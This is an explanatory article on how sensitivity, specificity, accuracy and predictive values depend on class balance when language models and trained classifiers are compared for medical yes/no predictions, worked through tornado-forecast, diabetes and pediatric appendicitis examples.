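# Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy in comparing language models for medical prediction, and the effect of class balance

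## Yes/no predictions in medicine and how they are scored

A binary clinical prediction is a yes or no answer to a question about one patient, such as whether the patient will die in hospital, has appendicitis, or will be in serious pain two days from now. Doctors have had scoring systems and statistical models to help them make these predictions for decades. More recently, researchers have begun asking large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, the same questions and comparing their answers with those of models built for the purpose. They check each system's predictions against what happened to the patients and summarize the results in a few numbers.

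Death in hospital is a simple example. When a patient arrives in intensive care, staff record some measurements, and a system has to predict from them whether the patient will leave the hospital alive. The outcome is known days or weeks later. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up this task for patients with bleeding in the brain in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*. They set the time of prediction at admission to intensive care, gave every system the same 18 measurements, and counted death from any cause during the hospital stay.

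Other studies make the prediction at a different time or predict a different outcome. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, looked at patients with cancer who were going home and predicted whether they would die within the next 90 days. Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Prediction of Cancer Pain Episodes*, predicted pain in people in hospital with lung cancer. They turned pain scores into a yes/no outcome by counting 4 or more on a numerical rating scale as a pain episode. To predict pain at 48 hours, they used only what staff had recorded in the first 24, since later notes could reveal the outcome.

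By convention, the event to be predicted is called the outcome, and a patient who has it is called positive, even if the event is harmful. In a mortality study, a patient who dies is therefore positive and a survivor is negative. The wording within a study can be the reverse, as in the prompts that Zhan and colleagues used, where the answer NEGATIVE stood for death.

### Four counts

In an invented example, a system predicts whether each of 100 patients in intensive care will die. It predicts death for 24 and survival for 76. In fact, 20 of the 100 die. Comparing each prediction with what happened sorts the patients into four groups.

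| | Patient died | Patient survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System predicted death | 16 true positives (TP) | 8 false positives (FP) | 24 |
| System predicted survival | 4 false negatives (FN) | 72 true negatives (TN) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

In these four names, "true" and "false" describe whether the prediction was right, and "positive" and "negative" describe what the prediction was. A false negative is a positive patient whom the system failed to flag, such as someone who died after a prediction of survival. A false positive is a negative patient whom the system flagged.

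Older medical writing can use "true positives" in a different sense. In *Diagnostic tests 1*, a short statistical note for doctors, Altman and Bland (1994) described a liver scan given to 344 patients and wrote of "258 true positives", meaning all 258 patients whose livers were abnormal. The scan detected 231 of them, and only those would be true positives in the table above.

### The ratios

Almost every number in a comparison of yes/no predictions is a ratio of these four counts. Six of them come up constantly.

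| Measure | What it is | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | Share of all patients who are positive | (TP + FN) / all | 20 / 100 = 0.20 |
| Sensitivity | Share of positive patients whom the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 16 / 20 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of negative patients whom the system does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 72 / 80 = 0.90 |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 88 / 100 = 0.88 |
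| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who are positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 16 / 24 = 0.67 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged patients who are negative | TN / (TN + FN) | 72 / 76 = 0.95 |

Prevalence is a property of the patients, not the system. Computer scientists usually speak of class balance instead, and they call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

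Sensitivity depends only on the 20 patients who died and specificity only on the 80 who survived, which is why studies report them together. A system that predicted death for everyone would have a perfect sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The predictive values measure how often each kind of prediction is right. They help a doctor on the ward, who does not know which patients will die, judge how far to trust a prediction. In the example, a prediction of death is right two times in three, and a prediction of survival is right about 19 times in 20.

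These two figures belong to this particular group of patients as much as to the system. Suppose a hospital moves the same system to an ordinary ward, where 50 patients in every 1,000 die, and suppose that sensitivity stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90. The system now flags 40 of the 50 who die, and also 95 of the 950 who survive. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are right, so the positive predictive value has fallen from 0.67 to 0.30. The negative predictive value has gone up, from 0.95 to 0.99. In general:

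PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

NPV = (specificity × (1 − π)) / ((1 − sensitivity) × π + specificity × (1 − π))

Altman and Bland gave these formulas in their follow-up note, *Diagnostic tests 2* (1994), and applied them to the liver scan. Three quarters of the scanned patients had abnormal livers, and a positive scan was right 88% of the time. In a clinic where only a quarter of patients had abnormal livers, a positive scan would be right 45% of the time.

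The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in different groups of patients. According to the tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, researchers generally consider the two stable for a given test, while predictive values shift with prevalence. The assumption is a reasonable first approximation, but it can fail because a hospital with more patients may also have different kinds of patients. If its dying patients are more obviously ill on arrival, the same system will identify more of them, and its sensitivity there will be higher.

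### Where the terms come from

Serologists were already assessing the sensitivity and specificity of blood tests for syphilis in the early twentieth century. The usual reference for the modern definitions is *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947), which compared four kinds of chest X-ray for finding tuberculosis in mass screening. Some 1,200 people at a veterans' institution were photographed in all four formats, and five specialists independently read every set of films. Yerushalmy proposed two measures for the comparison: sensitivity, "the probability of correct diagnosis" of positive cases, and specificity, the same probability for negative cases.

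Computing either measure required knowing who was really positive, and nobody knew. Treating the largest standard films as the truth did not solve this, because the specialists disagreed about those films too. One of them marked 100 people as suspicious, and another marked only about half as many. One specialist read the same films twice, and his first reading had missed 22% of the people he called positive on the second. Yerushalmy's first remedy was to count a person as positive only when several readers had independently said so.

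Sensitivity and specificity are measured against a reference, and they are only as reliable as that reference. Death in hospital is about as reliable a reference as there can be. A pain score is less reliable because it depends on when a nurse asks and how the patient feels about answering. Zhuang and colleagues also had to convert written descriptions of pain into numbers by rule before applying their cut-off of 4, and any mistake in that step would raise or lower the measured performance of every system they tested.

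### What the two errors cost

False negatives and false positives cause different harm. When a patient with cancer leaves hospital, the care team has to decide how soon to see the patient again and whether a conversation about prognosis and supportive care can wait until then. A wrong prediction of survival can mean that conversation never takes place. Zhan and colleagues cite a series of 358 patients who went from a cancer ward to a rehabilitation facility, 74 of whom died within 30 days. In intensive care, a false negative may lead staff to watch a patient less closely than they should.

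A false alarm usually does less harm to a patient than a missed death, but there can be many more false alarms. A wrong prediction of death can lead to extra tests, a longer stay in a scarce intensive-care bed, or a frightening and needless talk with the family. Each alarm also takes staff time, and staff who have answered many false ones may be slower to answer the next. On the ordinary ward in the example above, doctors and nurses would respond to 95 false alarms to catch 40 of the 50 deaths.

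Whether a missed case or a false alarm is worse depends on the condition and on how staff respond to an alarm. Zhuang and colleagues write that a missed pain episode delays pain relief, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment with side effects. They judge the missed episode to be more serious. Where the treatment is itself dangerous, such as surgery, a false alarm could well be worse.

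Accuracy gives a missed death and a false alarm the same weight. In the example, the system with 4 missed deaths and 8 false alarms has an accuracy of 0.88. A system that missed 12 of the 20 deaths and raised no false alarms would have the same accuracy, though few doctors would consider the two systems equivalent. Other measures calculated from the same four counts include F1, balanced accuracy and net benefit. Net benefit puts an explicit weight on the harm of a false alarm.

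### Three kinds of system

The studies that compare systems on such tasks mostly deal with three kinds.

A trained model learns from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. A common choice is XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Kuo and colleagues split the records of 1,451 patients into 1,016 for training and 435 for testing. For a new patient, a model of this kind produces a risk score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off called the decision threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Trained models work best with tables of numbers and categories, so researchers have to convert a doctor's free-text notes into a similar form before using them.

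In an LLM-only system, a language model makes the prediction itself, without training on the hospital's patients or on the outcome being predicted. It relies on the patient's record, written out as text, and on the medical knowledge from its general training. Researchers give it the record and the question in a text called the prompt, which can be simple. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on predicting risk from intensive-care data, includes two prompts that list the patient's measurements and instruct the model to reply immediately. One calls for a single digit, 0 for survival or 1 for death in hospital. The other calls for the probability of death as a number between 0 and 1.

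A reply of 0 or 1 can be counted directly as a true or false positive or negative. A probability must first be converted to a yes or no with a threshold, like the score of a trained model. When a language model writes "0.8", it is producing text, and there is no guarantee that eight in ten such patients will die. Kuo and colleagues call these outputs "probability-like" for that reason. Instead of using a number written by the model, Zhan and colleagues took the probability that it assigned internally to the answer word for death, rescaled against the alternative.

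A hybrid system combines a trained model with a language model. In the one Zhuang and colleagues built for cancer pain, the trained model scores each patient first. A score of 0.2 or lower, or 0.6 or higher, is final. If the score falls in between, the language model makes its own estimate from the patient's medication records, clinical notes and passages from treatment guidelines, and the final score is the average of the two. For example, a patient with a score of 0.40 from the trained model and 0.70 from the language model would get a final score of 0.55. This design aims to use the slower language model only where the trained model is unsure and the notes might resolve the uncertainty. The two models can also be combined in other ways, such as by adding the trained model's score to the language model's prompt.

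### Ways of prompting

A language model's predictions can also depend on how the prompt is written. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains only the instructions and the patient's data. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of example patients, usually with their outcomes. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model is instructed to write out its reasoning step by step before answering.

Researchers can combine examples with step-by-step reasoning, choosing the examples at random or looking for past patients who resemble the new one. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they take much less work than training. But each prompt produces its own set of predictions, and so its own four counts. A study that tests one language model with four prompts has four sensitivities and four specificities to report, and readers need to know which prompt produced each figure.

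## Why accuracy changes with the share of patients who have the outcome

A system's accuracy depends on the share of patients who have the outcome, as well as on its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a system flags 90% of positive patients and leaves 70% of negative patients unflagged. The same system would classify 72% of patients correctly in a hospital where 10% are positive, and 80% in a hospital where half are positive.

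This follows from the four counts. Among N patients with prevalence π, there are π × N positive patients. The system flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity, which gives sensitivity × π × N true positives. The other (1 − π) × N patients are negative, and the system leaves a share equal to its specificity unflagged, which gives specificity × (1 − π) × N true negatives. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

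accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

In the intensive-care example, with 20 deaths among 100 patients, accuracy is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.88, the same figure found by counting.

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity. The weight on sensitivity is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the outcome, and the weight on specificity is the share who don't. At a prevalence of 5%, specificity counts 19 times as much as sensitivity. At 50% they count equally, and accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy. A system has the same accuracy at every prevalence only if its sensitivity equals its specificity.

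*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of this relation in terms of errors, with separate weights for missed cases and false alarms. If both weights are 1, the formula gives the error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy.

The equation also works backwards. A reader who has a study's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy can calculate the prevalence in its test set:

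π = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

This is a quick way to check a published table, but it is unreliable when sensitivity and specificity are close together, because small rounding errors then change the answer a lot.

### The always-negative rule

A rule that never predicts the outcome has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 1 − π, where π is the share of patients who have the outcome. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a condition that appears in 5% of clinical notes. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and misses every case. A rule that always predicts the outcome has an accuracy of π.

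A system and the always-negative rule make different predictions only for the patients the system flags. Among these, the system is correct for the true positives and the rule for the false positives, so the system is more accurate only if it has more true positives than false positives, meaning a positive predictive value above 50%. On the ordinary ward described earlier, where 50 patients in 1,000 die, only 40 of the system's 135 alarms were correct. Its accuracy there is 89.5%, compared with 95% for predicting that everyone survives.

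People were already arguing about this in 1884, over tornadoes. That spring John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions would favor tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Finley published the results in July, with percentages of correct forecasts that mostly exceeded 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them into one table:

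| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster could do better "without any study of the meteorological record" by always forecasting no tornado. That would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Finley's 100 tornado forecasts included 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so each one was more likely to lower his accuracy than to raise it.

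Gilbert still described the forecasts as encouraging progress, in a passage that Halbert (2021) reproduces in *Library Series*. Gilbert thought the fallacy was to count forecasts of a rare event together with forecasts of a common one without any weighting. Finley had anticipated 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while the uniform forecast of no tornadoes would have anticipated none.

Gilbert also wrote that the uniform forecast would have scored higher in every period Finley reported. Murphy's breakdown supports this for each of the three months. In March, for example, the uniform forecast would have scored 98.3%, compared with Finley's 94.3%. But Finley did better for the eight-hour periods in May, scoring 98.6% where the uniform forecast would have scored 97.5%. He made ten tornado forecasts for those periods, and eight came true.

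The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure that November. In modern terms, it is sensitivity minus the share of negatives wrongly flagged, which for Finley's forecasts is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Making the same forecast every time scores 0 on this measure, however rare tornadoes are.

### When two models change places

Prevalence can change which of two models has the higher accuracy. In an invented example, model A flags fewer patients, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and model B flags more, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%.

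If 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, A misses 40 cases and raises 45 false alarms, for 85 errors and an accuracy of 91.5%. B misses only 10 cases but raises 270 false alarms, for 280 errors and an accuracy of 72%. If 500 of the 1,000 patients have the outcome, A misses 200 cases and raises 25 false alarms, while B misses 50 and raises 150. B is then more accurate, at 80% compared with 77.5% for A.

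The prevalence at which they tie is the break-even prevalence. Setting the two accuracies equal and collecting terms gives:

π × (sensitivity of B − sensitivity of A) = (1 − π) × (specificity of A − specificity of B)

The left side is what B gains over A by catching more positive patients. The right side is what B loses by flagging more negative ones. Solving for π:

break-even prevalence = (difference in specificity) / (difference in specificity + difference in sensitivity)

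For A and B this is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.30) = 0.45, so A is more accurate below a prevalence of about 45%, and B is more accurate above it.

| Prevalence | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Always-negative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.3% | 70.4% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 72.0% | 90.0% |
| 25% | 86.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 45.5% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 67.0% | 86.0% | 20.0% |

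The always-negative rule flags nobody, so it can be treated as a model with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. The same formula then gives the prevalence above which each model is more accurate than the rule, which is 7.7% for A and 25% for B. Below 7.7%, A is still more accurate than B, but the always-negative rule is more accurate than both.

If one model is at least as good as another on both sensitivity and specificity, both terms of its accuracy are at least as large, so it is at least as accurate at any prevalence. Prevalence can reverse the ranking only if one model has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity. This is common, since a model that flags more patients usually catches more cases and raises more false alarms. Such a reversal occurs in a study of suspected appendicitis, where the ranking of the models depends on the hospital.

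Computer scientists have long known about this problem. According to *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, an experiment that picks one best model for one class balance is "brittle", because that model may perform poorly when the balance changes. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* describes the cost curve, a graph that plots each model's expected cost against a quantity combining prevalence with the costs of false positives and false negatives. The graph shows where each model has the lowest expected cost. For a simple comparison of accuracy, the break-even formula gives the same information in one number.

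### A diabetes screen with 82% accuracy

Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DIASENTINEL*, trained a language model on hospital records to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within a year. On 4,982 patients held out from training, they report a sensitivity of 47.3%, a specificity of 84.3% and an accuracy of 82.1% at the default threshold. The prevalence calculated from these figures is (0.8434 − 0.8212) / (0.8434 − 0.4733) = 0.060, which matches their count of 300 patients who developed diabetes. Predicting that nobody would develop it gives an accuracy of 94.0%, about 12 points higher than the model's.

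Shueh and colleagues also report results at a slightly higher threshold, and they sort the same patients into high, medium and low risk. The tier sizes and the share of each tier that developed diabetes are enough to estimate the number of cases and false alarms at two much lower thresholds.

| Rule | Patients flagged | Cases found, of 300 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.0% |
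| Higher threshold | 750 | 131 | 619 | 84.2% |
| Default threshold | 875 | 142 | 733 | 82.1% |
| Flag the high-risk tier | 1,619 | about 189 | about 1,430 | about 69% |
| Flag the high- and medium-risk tiers | 2,803 | about 251 | about 2,552 | about 48% |

At the higher threshold, the system misses 11 more cases than at the default but raises 114 fewer false alarms. That is a net gain of 103 correct classifications, so accuracy rises by two percentage points even though the system finds fewer cases. Throughout the table, accuracy falls each time the number of cases found rises.

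Someone who chose among these rules by accuracy would turn the system off, even though its scores separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients. About 11.7% of patients in the high-risk tier developed diabetes, against 2.2% in the low-risk tier. Whether that justifies following up 1,619 people to reach 189 future cases depends on the cost of a follow-up and how much early treatment helps, and accuracy reflects neither. Shueh and colleagues chose the high-risk cut-off to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and the medium-risk cut-off to catch at least 90% of cases in their validation data, rather than using accuracy to set the tiers.

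On half of the held-out patients, XGBoost had a sensitivity of 67.3% and a specificity of 70.6%, against 66.0% and 70.4% for the language model. If those rates held, XGBoost would be more accurate at any prevalence, because it is higher on both measures. But the difference in sensitivity amounts to about two patients, far too few to establish that XGBoost is better.

### Balanced test sets

Prevalence varies widely between prediction tasks, even within one hospital. In MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, 2.9% of hospital admissions and 7.8% of intensive-care stays end in death, according to the training-set counts in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026). About 20% of discharges lead to another admission within 30 days. Always predicting that the outcome will not occur would give accuracies of about 97%, 92% and 80%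 on these three tasks, so an accuracy of 90% would be poor on the first two and good on the third.

Researchers often change the prevalence on purpose by keeping all or most of the positive patients and only some of the negative ones. One reason is the cost of querying a language model. A sample of 1,000 hospital admissions at the natural rate would include only about 29 deaths, too few to measure sensitivity well, while a balanced sample of the same size would include 500. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) cut its laboratory and chest X-ray data to at most 1,000 positives and an equal number of negatives to stay within budget, because several of its methods query a language model once per record.

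A balanced test set is a reasonable way to estimate sensitivity and specificity, because each uses only one group of patients. Accuracy on a balanced set, however, describes a population that may not exist. When half the patients have the outcome, missing 10% of them lowers accuracy as much as false alarms for 10% of the other patients. In ordinary use, where the outcome is much less common, those false alarms would lower accuracy far more than the missed cases. A rule that always predicts no outcome scores only 50% on a balanced set.

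The model with the highest accuracy on balanced data can also be less accurate than another model on data with a different balance. In the same study, the validation set for predicting transfer to intensive care has 50 positives among 100 patients, while the test set has 85 among 2,037, or about 4%. Model B would be more accurate than model A on such a validation set, but on such a test set B's accuracy would be 71% and A's would be 94%.

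Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the same models on two sets of hospital patients with very different prevalence. In the older database, MIMIC-III, 10.8% of patients died. GRASP, a neural network that learns from groups of similar patients, predicted death with an accuracy of 89.4%, almost the same as the always-negative rule would score, and its sensitivity was only 5%. In MIMIC-IV, where the researchers included only a sample of the survivors, 38.1% of patients died. GRASP's accuracy was lower, at 79.3%, but the always-negative rule would have scored 62%, and GRASP's sensitivity was 51%.

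Jeon and colleagues write that they kept 2,152 patients who died and sampled 10,000 who did not, which would make the prevalence about 18%. But the sensitivity, specificity and accuracy they report for their own system, TRACER, imply a prevalence of 38%, which is also the figure in their results table. Their description of the sampling must therefore be incomplete or wrong.

Prevalence can change when labels are corrected, even if the patients stay the same. Jeon and colleagues found errors in PyHealth, a software package that earlier studies had used to label the data. After they corrected the dates used to determine whether a patient had returned to hospital within 15 days, the share of readmitted patients in MIMIC-III fell from 54.8% to 21.6%. A rule that predicts no readmission for every patient would have been 45% accurate on the old labels and 78% accurate on the new ones, so accuracies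 from before and after the correction are not comparable.

Balancing the classes also raises the positive predictive value. In *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction*, a model for heart disease has a positive predictive value of 77% when half the patients have the disease and 27% when one in ten does.

### Re-weighting results to the place of use

A reader can estimate a system's accuracy and predictive value in another setting by putting the study's sensitivity and specificity, along with an estimate of the prevalence in that setting, into the formulas. On the sampled MIMIC-IV patients, TRACER had a sensitivity of 77.2% and a specificity of 96.9%. At a prevalence of 38.1%, these give an accuracy of 89.4% and a positive predictive value of 94%. At 2.9%, the share of MIMIC-IV admissions that end in death, the accuracy would be 96.3% and the positive predictive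 value 42%.

| | Prevalence 38.1% | Prevalence 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| TRACER's accuracy | 89.4% | 96.3% |
| Always-negative rule's accuracy | 61.9% | 97.1% |
| TRACER's positive predictive value | 94% | 42% |

TRACER's accuracy rises but is lower than the always-negative rule's, and most of its positive predictions are now wrong. The 2.9% is only a rough guide to the rate where such a system might be used, because it covers all admissions. Jeon and colleagues included only patients with at least two hospital visits, who may be more likely to die.

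Researchers with patient-level data can get the same result by weighting each patient. A positive patient is weighted by π in the place of use divided by π in the test set, and a negative patient by (1 − π) in the place of use divided by (1 − π) in the test set. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) includes the same weights as a way to train on several collections of recordings with different shares of depressed speakers.

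Suppose model B's test set has 100 positive and 100 negative patients, but the prevalence where the model will be used is 10%. To match that prevalence, each positive patient gets a weight of 0.2 and each negative patient 1.8. B's 90 true positives then count as 18, its 10 false negatives as 2, its 70 true negatives as 126 and its 30 false positives as 54. The weighted accuracy is 144 out of 200, or 72%, as in the earlier calculation. The positive predictive value drops from 75% to 25%.

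When a study leaves out specificity, it can still be calculated from the sensitivity, the positive predictive value and the share of patients who have the outcome. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) gives the example of a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% positive predictive value on a test set where 80% of patients are positive. Out of 100 patients, it flags 72 of the 80 positives. Those 72 are 90% of the patients it flags, so it also flags 8 of the 20 negatives, and its specificity is only 60%. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where 20% of patients are positive, it would flag 18 positives and 32 negatives out of 100, and its positive predictive value would be 36%.

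Like the earlier calculation for the ordinary ward, these calculations work only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new place. A non-medical test in *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows that the formula can predict well when those rates are right. A detector's alarms were right 100% and 91% of the time on two datasets where most items were positive. On a third, with a prevalence of 10.5%, they were right 18.3% of the time, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. However, the prediction used the sensitivity measured on the third dataset itself, which a hospital would not know before trying a system on its own patients.

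Re-weighting also leaves the system unchanged. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of software for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, a shift in prevalence affects the calibration of a model's scores and the rule that turns them into decisions, as well as how its performance is measured. A risk score fitted to a balanced set will usually be too high on a ward where few patients have the outcome, so the hospital may need to recalibrate it or choose another threshold.

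Measured specificity also depends on how the researchers chose the negative patients. A random sample gives a fair estimate, even if it is a small share of the original group. If the researchers pick healthy volunteers, or leave out patients whose diagnosis was uncertain, the negatives become easier to recognize and the measured specificity is too high. Re-weighting cannot correct this error, which matters most at low prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, model A's positive predictive value is 20% if its specificity is 95%, but 11% if its specificity is really 90%.

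## An appendicitis study in which the ranking depends on the hospital

Appendicitis is hard to diagnose in children because many other illnesses cause abdominal pain and vomiting, and young children often cannot say where it hurts. A missed case can lead to a burst appendix, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) built a system called ClaMPAPP to help diagnose appendicitis and compared it with six language models that made the diagnosis themselves. They tested all seven on children from two German hospitals, and appendicitis was much more common in one test set than in the other. They published all four counts for every system, so a reader can work out how much of the change in ranking between the hospitals came from prevalence.

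### A language model that only extracts features

In ClaMPAPP, an XGBoost classifier makes the prediction, and the language model only processes text. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, turns a doctor's note into a table of 36 features, such as the child's age, white blood cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. A separate program marks any value outside fixed limits as missing. For example, age must be between 0 and 18, and body temperature between 35 and 42°C. The classifier, which can handle missing values, then calculates a risk score, and the language model writes a summary for the doctor.

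This design lets a trained classifier work from a doctor's prose, and the classifier always gives the same diagnosis for the same values. The extraction step is the design's weak point because the program can catch only impossible values. If the language model copied a temperature of 37.8 as 378, the program would discard the value, but it would accept 38.7.

The six competing systems used only an LLM. Three were large commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3-pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The others were MedGemma-4b, a small medical model; OASST-Pythia-12B, an open-source chat assistant; and Llama-3.1-8B on its own. Each received the whole note and had to answer yes or no.

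### The results in Regensburg and Düsseldorf

Bateni and Abdolali used records of 782 children from a hospital in Regensburg. They trained the classifier on 580 and tested every system on the other 202, of whom 86 (43%) had appendicitis. The percentages and balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) in the tables below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Regensburg, 86 of 202 positive | Missed cases | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
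|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP (hybrid) | 2 | 28 | 97.7% | 75.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 91.9% | 62.9% | 75.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 80.2% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% |
| MedGemma | 40 | 13 | 53.5% | 88.8% | 73.8% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 58.1% | 77.6% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 21 | 47 | 75.6% | 59.5% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| OASST-Pythia | 1 | 113 | 98.8% | 2.6% | 43.6% | 50.7% |
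| Always-negative rule | 86 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 57.4% | 50.0% |

The hybrid had higher sensitivity and specificity than GPT-5.5, o3-pro and Llama, so if those rates stayed the same, it would be more accurate than any of them at every prevalence.

The second test set came from a hospital in Düsseldorf and included 301 children, of whom 230 (76%) had appendicitis. Bateni and Abdolali did not use these children's data for training or for choosing a threshold.

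| Düsseldorf, 230 of 301 positive | Missed cases | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP (hybrid) | 15 | 43 | 93.5% | 39.4% | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| OASST-Pythia | 18 | 63 | 92.2% | 11.3% | 73.1% | 51.7% |
| o3-pro | 67 | 16 | 70.9% | 77.5% | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 10 | 66.1% | 85.9% | 70.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 57 | 31 | 75.2% | 56.3% | 70.8% | 65.8% |
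| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76 | 13 | 67.0% | 81.7% | 70.4% | 74.3% |
| MedGemma | 89 | 17 | 61.3% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Always-positive rule | 0 | 71 | 100% | 0% | 76.4% | 50.0% |

Predicting appendicitis for every child would have been 76.4% accurate, better than any of the six LLM-only systems. The hybrid classified 13 more children correctly than this rule would have. It correctly ruled out appendicitis in 28 of the 71 children who did not have it, but missed 15 children who did.

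High accuracy in such a group can mean little. OASST-Pythia flagged 198 of the 202 children in Regensburg and 275 of the 301 in Düsseldorf, so it was close to an always-positive rule at both hospitals. Its accuracy was 43.6% in Regensburg and 73.1% in Düsseldorf, which moved it from last place to second, ahead of GPT-5.5. Its balanced accuracy was about 51% at both hospitals, hardly better than guessing.

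Bateni and Abdolali emphasize that the hybrid had the highest accuracy and F1 score in both hospitals. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and ignores true negatives, so it also gives high scores to systems that flag most patients when the outcome is common. In Düsseldorf, the hybrid's F1 was 0.881, while the always-positive rule would have scored 0.866, again better than every LLM-only system.

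In Düsseldorf, GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy of the seven, and the hybrid ranked fifth. GPT-5.5 missed 78 cases and raised 10 false alarms, while the hybrid missed 15 and raised 43. By the break-even formula, the hybrid is more accurate than GPT-5.5 above a prevalence of about 63% and less accurate below it. Above about 86%, the always-positive rule would be more accurate than both.

In Düsseldorf, the hybrid also improved less on its own language model, Llama, than the missed cases suggest. Llama missed 57 cases when it made the diagnosis alone and the hybrid missed 15, which Bateni and Abdolali present as evidence for their design. But the hybrid also flagged more children, 258 against Llama's 204, and the two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy. In Regensburg, the hybrid was far better than Llama on both sensitivity and specificity.

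### Separating prevalence from performance

Appendicitis was more common in Düsseldorf, and the systems' sensitivities and specificities were also different there. To separate the two effects, the table below applies each hospital's sensitivity and specificity to the other hospital's prevalence. The first and last columns are the accuracies that Bateni and Abdolali measured.

| Accuracy | Regensburg rates, prevalence 43% | Regensburg rates, prevalence 76% | Düsseldorf rates, prevalence 43% | Düsseldorf rates, prevalence 76% |
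|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP (hybrid) | 85.1% | 92.5% | 62.4% | 80.7% |
| o3-pro | 75.2% | 85.0% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| MedGemma | 73.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% | 62.7% | 75.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 66.3% | 71.8% | 64.4% | 70.8% |
| OASST-Pythia | 43.6% | 76.1% | 45.7% | 73.1% |

The difference in prevalence alone explains OASST-Pythia's rise. With the same sensitivity and specificity as in Regensburg, it would have had an accuracy of 76.1% in a group with Düsseldorf's prevalence of appendicitis, passing Llama, Claude Opus and MedGemma. Llama would also have passed Claude Opus and MedGemma.

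The higher prevalence alone would not have put OASST-Pythia ahead of GPT-5.5 or o3-pro, however. The break-even prevalence between OASST-Pythia and GPT-5.5 is about 79% with the Regensburg rates and 74% with the Düsseldorf rates. Düsseldorf's prevalence of 76.4% is between the two, so this reversal required both the higher prevalence and the changed rates. Even then, OASST-Pythia classified only seven more children correctly than GPT-5.5.

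GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 70.8% in Düsseldorf, although the higher prevalence alone would have raised it to 78.0%, and the new sensitivity and specificity alone to 77.5%. GPT-5.5 missed a larger share of cases there and had fewer false alarms. This change would have improved accuracy in a group with few cases, but it lowered accuracy in Düsseldorf, where three quarters of the children had appendicitis.

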